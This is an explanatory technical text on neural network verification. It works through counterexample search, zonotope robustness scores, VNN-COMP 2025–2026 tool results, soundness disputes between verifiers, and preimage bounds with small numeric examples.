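Most verifiers start by searching for a counterexample, because running a network is far faster than proving something about it. If the search fails, they compute an outer bound. If the bound doesn't settle the property, they split the problem and try again on the pieces.

Suppose we want to check y ≤ 1.8 for the small network y = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂). A gradient search might start at (0.5, 0.2), where y = 1 and the gradient is (2, 0). The search raises x₁ until it reaches the edge of the input square at (1, 0.2), where y = 2. The verifier returns "violated" along with this input.

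For y ≤ 2.6, the search fails because no output exceeds 2. The triangle relaxation gives an upper bound of 3 on the whole square, which is too high to prove the property. Cutting the square along x₂ = 0 lowers the bound only to 2.67, so the verifier also cuts both halves along x₁ = 0. The upper bound is then 1 on the two left squares and 2.5 on the two right squares, so the property holds.

A verifier that splits only the input square never finishes checking y ≤ 2, because its bound always stays slightly above 2. It returns "unknown" when time runs out. Splitting on the signs of the two neurons proves the property with four pieces.

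Not every tool uses all these steps. Ladner and colleagues describe a deliberately minimal verifier, SuperSimple, which runs projected gradient descent (PGD), then CROWN, then CROWN with adjusted slopes. If none of these settles the property, it stops without splitting. NNV first tries a fixed number of sampled inputs, then star sets with increasingly tight relaxations, and finally exact star sets if the network is small enough.

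### The robustness score of a zonotope

A set-based method can also answer a yes-or-no question after it has computed the output set. For a classifier, Kopetzki and Günnemann reduce each output zonotope to one number per rival class, which they call a robustness score.

Let a be the predicted class and b a rival. A point of the zonotope has the form p = c + Σβᵢgᵢ, so the margin of a over b is

p_a − p_b = (c_a − c_b) + Σᵢ βᵢ(g_{i,a} − g_{i,b}).

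Each multiplier can be chosen separately between −1 and 1. The sum is lowest when every βᵢ sits at the end that makes its term negative, which gives

s_b = c_a − c_b − Σᵢ |g_{i,a} − g_{i,b}|.

If the output set consists of several zonotopes, the score is the smallest one among them.

As with interval bounds, the check has to subtract one class score from the other before bounding the result. Suppose the class scores are 2 + β and 1 + β, with the same β between −1 and 1. Their separate ranges, [1, 3] and [0, 2], overlap, but the robustness score is 2 − 1 − |1 − 1| = 1, so the first class always scores higher.

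As explained in the first section, an outer bound certifies label a when the label's score against every rival is positive. An inner bound proves that at least one input in the set does not receive label a when the score against some rival is negative.

(Kopetzki and Günnemann state that such an input receives label b, which need not be true with three or more classes. Suppose the scores are 2 + β₁ for a, 1 + β₂ for b and 1.5 + β₂ for a third class. The robustness score of a against b is −1, but the third class always beats b. The label does change, to the third class.)

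Outer and inner bounds together also give a range for the smallest real margin. If the outer bound gives −0.2 and the inner bound gives 0.3, we can't prove from them that the network is robust or that it isn't, but we know the smallest margin lies between those two numbers. A verifier that ran out of time on the same problem would return only "unknown".

The score has a gradient with respect to the network's weights, so it can also be used in training. For each correctly classified example, Kopetzki and Günnemann add a penalty equal to the largest value of ReLU(−s_b) over the rivals. Clothing classifiers trained with this penalty were more robust than normally trained ones. They were also slightly more accurate, at 92 per cent with the penalty from the start and 93 per cent with the penalty added to an already trained network, compared with 91 per cent for normal training.

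### RsO and RsU against verifiers and attacks

Kopetzki and Günnemann compared their outer bound, RsO, with three verifiers by counting the inputs whose label each method could certify. Of the verifiers, DeepZ uses the parallelogram rule for zonotopes, DeepPoly traces linear bounds back to the input, and RefineZono tightens zonotope bounds with exact solvers. They also compared their inner bound, RsU, with PGD attacks by counting the inputs on which each method found a change of label.

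Three kinds of input set were used. A cube lets each feature change up to the same limit, and a box allows a different limit for each feature. A coupled set lets all features rise or fall together by up to ε, and lets each one also vary separately by up to a much smaller amount δ.

| Input set | RsO against DeepZ, DeepPoly and RefineZono | RsU against PGD |
|---|---|---|
| cube | similar | similar |
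| box | similar | RsU slightly better |
| coupled | RsO better | RsU better |

So the new outer bound had no clear advantage on ordinary boxes. That fits the earlier small examples, where neither RsO's range nor the parallelogram rule's contained the other.

The methods can give different results on coupled sets. Suppose a classifier's margin is 0.5 + x₁ − x₂, the shared change is at most ε = 0.9, and each input's own change is at most δ = 0.1. The shared change cancels, so the margin can fall only to 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3 and the label is safe. A verifier that accepts only boxes must let each input vary by 1 independently, which gives a lowest margin of 0.5 − 2 = −1.5.

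It is unclear how much of RsO's advantage comes from this effect. The paper explains how the PGD attack handled coupled sets, but not what form the other verifiers received them in. If they received an enclosing box, the test mainly compared input formats. DeepZ works with zonotopes, so its method does not rule out a coupled input set.

The networks were also very small. The handwritten-digit network had a single hidden layer of 15 neurons. For the image classifiers, the team first reduced each picture from 784 pixels to 30 numbers by principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which the pictures vary most. This reduction changes the meaning of a coupled set, because raising all 30 numbers together does not brighten the picture as raising all 784 pixels would.

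On a deeper clothing classifier, with five hidden layers of 30 neurons, RsO could need 2¹⁵⁰ zonotopes in the worst case. Kopetzki and Günnemann capped the number of zonotopes and gradually raised the cap. The number of certified inputs rose until the cap reached 10,000 and then stayed level, so most of the possible zonotopes made no difference to the verdicts.

The exact method didn't always reach an answer either. On 29 iris flowers with small perturbations, RsO certified every label, while the exact method certified 28 and rejected one because it could not solve an underlying optimisation problem.

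### Questions that one output set can answer

One output set contains the margins against all rival classes, so it shows which classes the network might confuse, a detail missing from a single verdict of "not robust". This is useful when some confusions matter more than others. Kopetzki and Günnemann give the example of a network that sorts breast tissue into six classes from nine electrical measurements. The carcinoma class was robust against all the others. Fibro-adenoma, mastopathy and glandular tissue were not robust against each other, but the doctors who collected the data consider those distinctions minor.

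The clothing classifier had a similar pattern. Pullovers were less robust against tops and coats, which have a similar outline, than against trousers, dresses, sandals, bags and boots. This suggests that the network relies heavily on shape.

A verifier can also produce these tables by checking each rival class separately, which takes nine checks per image when there are ten classes. The set-based method needs one pass and nine subtractions of the kind above, but all nine scores then depend on the same approximation.

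The scores can also help identify predictions that are likely to be wrong. On clothing images, Kopetzki and Günnemann treated a prediction as reliable if its robustness score exceeded a threshold, and compared this rule with one based on the network's confidence.

| Rule | Reliable predictions accepted | Unreliable predictions caught | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| RsO score | 90.5% | 75.0% | 89.5% |
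| network's confidence | 92.0% | 71.4% | 90.7% |

The gain in unreliable predictions, which the paper calls significant, could come from a single prediction, since the two percentages are consistent with 21 and 20 out of 28. The simpler rule was also more accurate overall.

For regression models, Kopetzki and Günnemann turn their definition of robustness (no output's range may be wider than the range of the inputs) into a training objective by adding

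ReLU(largest output width − input width)

to the usual loss. The penalty is zero once the model meets the definition. They tested it on two data sets, one about the age of abalone (a kind of sea snail) and one about the noise of aircraft wings. Both networks ended up with smaller output sets than under normal training. Mixup, a method that trains on blends of pairs of examples, seemed to make the output sets larger.

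The paper's figures suggest a real loss of accuracy, although it reports no significant loss. The test error rose from 0.20 to 0.24 on the abalone data and by 50%, from 0.12 to 0.18, on the wing data.

The size of an output set can also be used to rank inputs by influence. To measure one feature's influence, Kopetzki and Günnemann let it vary widely, allow every other feature to change by only 0.01, and compute the size of the resulting output set. In the small network around (0, 0), x₁ ranks first because varying it by 1 gives outputs from 0 to 2, while varying x₂ by 1 gives outputs from 0 to 1.01.

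The slope at one point can miss an input's influence on the output. At (0.5, 0), the slope in x₂ is zero, but raising x₂ to 1 increases the output from 1 to 1.5.

For wines described by 13 chemical measurements, RsO ranked four different features as most important across the samples. Integrated gradients, which adds up slopes along a path to the input, ranked only three of those four first. LIME, which fits a simple model around the input, ranked five different features first. Without a known correct ranking, we can't tell from these counts which method is right.

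The paper's measure of size is also flawed because it adds up the sizes of all the pieces, which counts any overlap more than once. In the small network, three of the four linear regions each produce the full range [0, 2], so the widths of these ranges add up to 6, although their union has width 2. A feature that makes many neurons switch could therefore rank too high.

### Why one direction takes less work than a whole set

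To prove y ≤ 2.6, a verifier needs only an upper bound on y, so it can choose its linear bounds to make that upper bound tight. A zonotope method fixes the slope at each neuron during the forward pass, regardless of which outputs matter, and must then use the same slopes for every property it checks.

The difference grows with the number of outputs. A ten-class classifier has an output set in ten dimensions, but a robustness check needs only the nine margins between the predicted class and the others. Its result doesn't depend on whether all ten scores rise together or how two losing classes compare.

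A yes-or-no check can also stop early. In the example above, the two left-hand squares had an upper bound of 1, far below the limit, so the verifier could discard them at once. A method for computing an accurate output set has to keep refining those squares, because their outputs belong to the set too. When a property is false, the verifier can stop as soon as it finds one input that violates it.

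Deciding even one property is NP-hard, so a yes-or-no check is no faster in the worst case. It saves computation on problems where a few well-chosen bounds are enough to decide the property.

In practice the two approaches overlap. The verifiers CORA and PyRAT propagate zonotopes through the network, and NNV and nnenum propagate star sets. All four compute an enclosure of the output set, compare it with the property, and refine it only where the comparison fails.

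### What verifiers could solve in 2025 and 2026

In 2026 the main track of VNN-COMP, the annual verification competition, had 3,373 problems in 24 groups. All tools ran on rented computers of equal cost. The table lists eight of the 13 tools that Ladner and colleagues compared.

| Tool | Main method | Properties proved | Violations found | Share solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | linear bounds and splitting | 1,982 | 1,182 | 93.8% |
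| Vibecheck | linear bounds, zonotopes, star sets and splitting | 1,947 | 1,161 | 92.1% |
| PyRAT | zonotopes and splitting | 1,586 | 1,093 | 79.4% |
| NeuralSAT | logic solver combined with outer bounds | 1,639 | 998 | 78.2% |
| NNV | star sets | 1,028 | 963 | 59.0% |
| CORA | zonotopes and splitting | 878 | 898 | 52.7% |
| SuperSimple | PGD and linear bounds, no splitting | 544 | 1,007 | 46.0% |
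| SobolBox | sampling and local search | 204 | 355 | 16.6% |

Several tools skipped some groups, so a low share may reflect missing features as well as weak bounds. Vibecheck, new in 2026, came within 56 problems of the winner. Its two developers had the coding agent Claude Code write it over two months.

Finding a bad input is often easy when one exists, and most of the computing effort goes into proving that none does. With a plain gradient attack, for example, SuperSimple found 85 per cent as many violations as α,β-CROWN, but without splitting it proved only 27 per cent as many properties.

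The overall share also depends on the mix of problems. One group of 1,080 problems, out of 3,373 in total, involves a tiny sentence classifier with about 4,000 weights, and α,β-CROWN solved all of them. Without that group, its share falls to 90.9 per cent.

| Networks | Weights | Inputs | Problems | Solved by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu, aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 5 | 186 | 100% |
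| VGG-16, photographs | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 | 100% |
| TinyImageNet, small photographs | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 200 | 88.5% |
| CIFAR-100, small photographs | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 200 | 80.0% |
| vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 200 | 61.5% |

Size alone is a poor guide to difficulty. The largest network was solved completely, partly because some of its properties let only a single pixel change. The transformers have about 2,000 times fewer weights, but their attention layers combine values in ways that are harder to bound than ReLU. The organisers of the transformer group also made it deliberately hard by removing every image that a basic CROWN-like method could verify and every image on which a strong attack succeeded.

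Six image classifiers that their developer had trained to be easy to certify provide a less selective test. Before the competition, α,β-CROWN attempted 60,000 robustness problems on these networks, with a limit of 1,000 seconds each. It timed out on 2,994 of them, or 5 per cent, and on 14 per cent of those for the worst network.

Verifiers have improved a lot since researchers first posed the ACAS Xu problems in 2017. At that time, verification took days on some problems and never finished on others. In 2026, three tools solved all 186 with a limit of 116 seconds per problem.

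The 2025 results are similar. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that α,β-CROWN solved 2,575 of the 2,699 problems in the main track's 16 groups, or 95.4 per cent. The share was slightly lower in 2026, but the main track had by then added harder groups such as the transformers, so the drop doesn't mean the tool got worse.

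### When verifiers disagree

Two sound verifiers can never return opposite answers about the same mathematical property, but real tools did so repeatedly in 2025, often because of tiny rounding differences.

Kaulen and colleagues found counterexamples that broke a property on one computer but not on another, so they scored the competition twice. One version accepted only counterexamples that broke the property with no error allowed when the organisers ran them, and the other allowed an error of one millionth. In a group of 200 CIFAR-100 problems, NNV reported that the property held in 190 and α,β-CROWN reported violations in 29, so the two tools disagreed on at least 19. Both still earned full points under the exact version, and NNV won the group. When the small error was allowed, 19 of NNV's answers counted as wrong and its score for the group fell to zero.

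The SoundnessBench problems are designed to expose this kind of error, with counterexamples hidden where ordinary attacks rarely find them. In 2025, α,β-CROWN found violations in all 50 problems. CORA had reported that 18 of the properties held, and NeuralSAT had reported that 12 did. Neither tool lost any points for these 30 wrong answers under the exact scoring.

Sampling produced far more wrong answers. SobolBox spreads samples evenly over the input set, improves the most extreme ones by local search, and reports that a property holds if the resulting range of outputs contains no violation. Its developer describes these verdicts as "high-confidence but unsound". In 2025, the exact scoring accepted 795 of its "holds" answers for the sentence classifier, which has 30 inputs, but scoring with the small tolerance accepted only 413. Its answers were all correct on a group of networks with just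 two inputs. The earlier results on sampling would lead us to expect this pattern.

For 2026 the organisers tightened the rules for counterexamples, as described in the first section. The number of wrong answers is still hard to interpret, because it includes badly recorded counterexamples as well as false proofs. α,β-CROWN had one wrong answer, while the tool Agate had 955, which its developer blamed on a late bug in the code that writes counterexamples to a file.

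The competition has no way to catch a false proof if nobody finds a counterexample. On the transformer problems, the tool ACT reported that all 200 properties held, while α,β-CROWN proved only 123. No tool found a violation, so ACT received full points. ACT may have better bounds for transformers, or some of its 200 proofs may be wrong. The benchmark's developers had warned that it might not reveal unsound verifiers, because they had removed the images with known counterexamples. To remedy this, Ladner and colleagues name a long-term goal of making each verifier output a proof that a separate program can check.

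### Recovering a range by repeated checks

Someone who has only a yes-or-no verifier can still measure a range by bisection. Suppose we know that the largest output lies in an interval of width 4. We check whether the output always stays below the midpoint. If it does, the largest output is in the lower half of the interval, and if not, it is in the upper half. Each check halves the interval, so after q checks its width is

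4 / 2^q.

Nine checks are enough to locate one end of the range to within 0.01, because they leave a width of 0.0078, while eight leave 0.0156.

For the small network, interval propagation gives the starting interval [0, 4]. Checking the midpoint of the remaining interval each time, we find that y ≤ 2 holds, y ≤ 1 fails and y ≤ 1.5 fails. After nine checks we know that the maximum lies between 1.992 and 2. A counterexample can speed this up because the network attains its output value, so the maximum is at least that large. If the check y ≤ 1 fails at the input (1, 0), where the output is 2, we know after two checks that the maximum is exactly 2.

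The number of checks grows slowly with the accuracy, but each check may get harder. A rough bound is enough to prove a limit far above the true maximum. If we cut the input square into equal squares, halving the side each time, we need four squares to prove y ≤ 2.6 and 16,384 to prove y ≤ 2.01. This method can't prove y ≤ 2, the first check in the bisection, however small the squares. When the verifier returns "unknown", we can continue with limits on either side of the undecided one. The highest limit that fails and the lowest limit that holds then enclose the maximum, much as an inner and an outer bound would.

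Finding both ends of one output's range takes 18 checks from the same starting width. An autoencoder with 784 output pixels would need 14,112 checks, and the result would be only a box. Checking more directions would bring the result closer to the convex hull of the output set, but it could never show a notch in the set.

A verifier can test for a notch if someone knows where to look. For the flattened zonotope from the first section, it could prove that no output falls in a small box around the point (3, 2.25). Computing the output set piece by piece, as RsO does, leaves that notch empty without anyone having to specify its location.

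### For what share of the inputs a property holds

A yes-or-no check returns "violated" whether a property fails for one input in a million or for half of them. Preimage bounds distinguish these cases by approximating the set of inputs that satisfy the property from inside and outside. The volumes of the inner and outer bounds give lower and upper limits on the share of inputs for which the property holds.

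PREMAP builds both bounds from linear relaxations of the network. Suppose the property is y ≤ 1 on the small network. Over the whole input square, the upper line is y ≤ x₁ + 2, which guarantees the property only on the edge x₁ = −1, which has no area. The lower line, y ≥ 2x₁, shows that the property fails wherever x₁ > 0.5. So at this stage, the share of the square where the property holds could be anything from 0 to 75 per cent.

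PREMAP then splits the input set and computes new lines on each piece. If we cut the square into four, the property holds everywhere in the two left-hand squares. In the upper right square the new upper line is y ≤ 1.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ + 0.5, which stays below 1 in the triangle with corners (0, 0), (1/3, 0) and (0, 1). The lower right square contains the mirror image of this triangle.

| Pieces | Property certainly holds for | Property can hold for at most |
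|---|---|---|
| whole square | 0% | 75% |
| four equal squares | 58.3% | 75% |
| four sign patterns | 68.75% | 68.75% |

The exact share is 68.75 per cent. The pieces don't overlap, so we can add their areas. We can stop the process at any time and still have valid bounds. The inner bound also shows which inputs are safe. Here they include the whole left half of the square, which we couldn't tell from the verdict "violated" or the output range [0, 2].

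The original PREMAP worked for fully connected networks with a moderate number of inputs. The 2025 successor by Björklund and colleagues adds tighter bounds, sampling that adapts to the problem and better rules for choosing where to split. These changes made the method much faster and extended it to convolutional networks that the original could not handle. One application is classifying traffic signs partly obscured by a patch or unusual lighting. Because the pixels under a patch can take almost any value, some pattern will often fool the classifier, so the share of patterns that do is more informative than a yes-or-no answer.

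That share treats all inputs in the set as equally likely, so, like the guarantees from samples, it doesn't protect against an attacker who can choose the pattern. Volumes are also hard to compute when the network has many inputs, so both methods estimate them by sampling. This adds statistical error to the reported share but doesn't affect the proof that the property holds throughout the inner bound.
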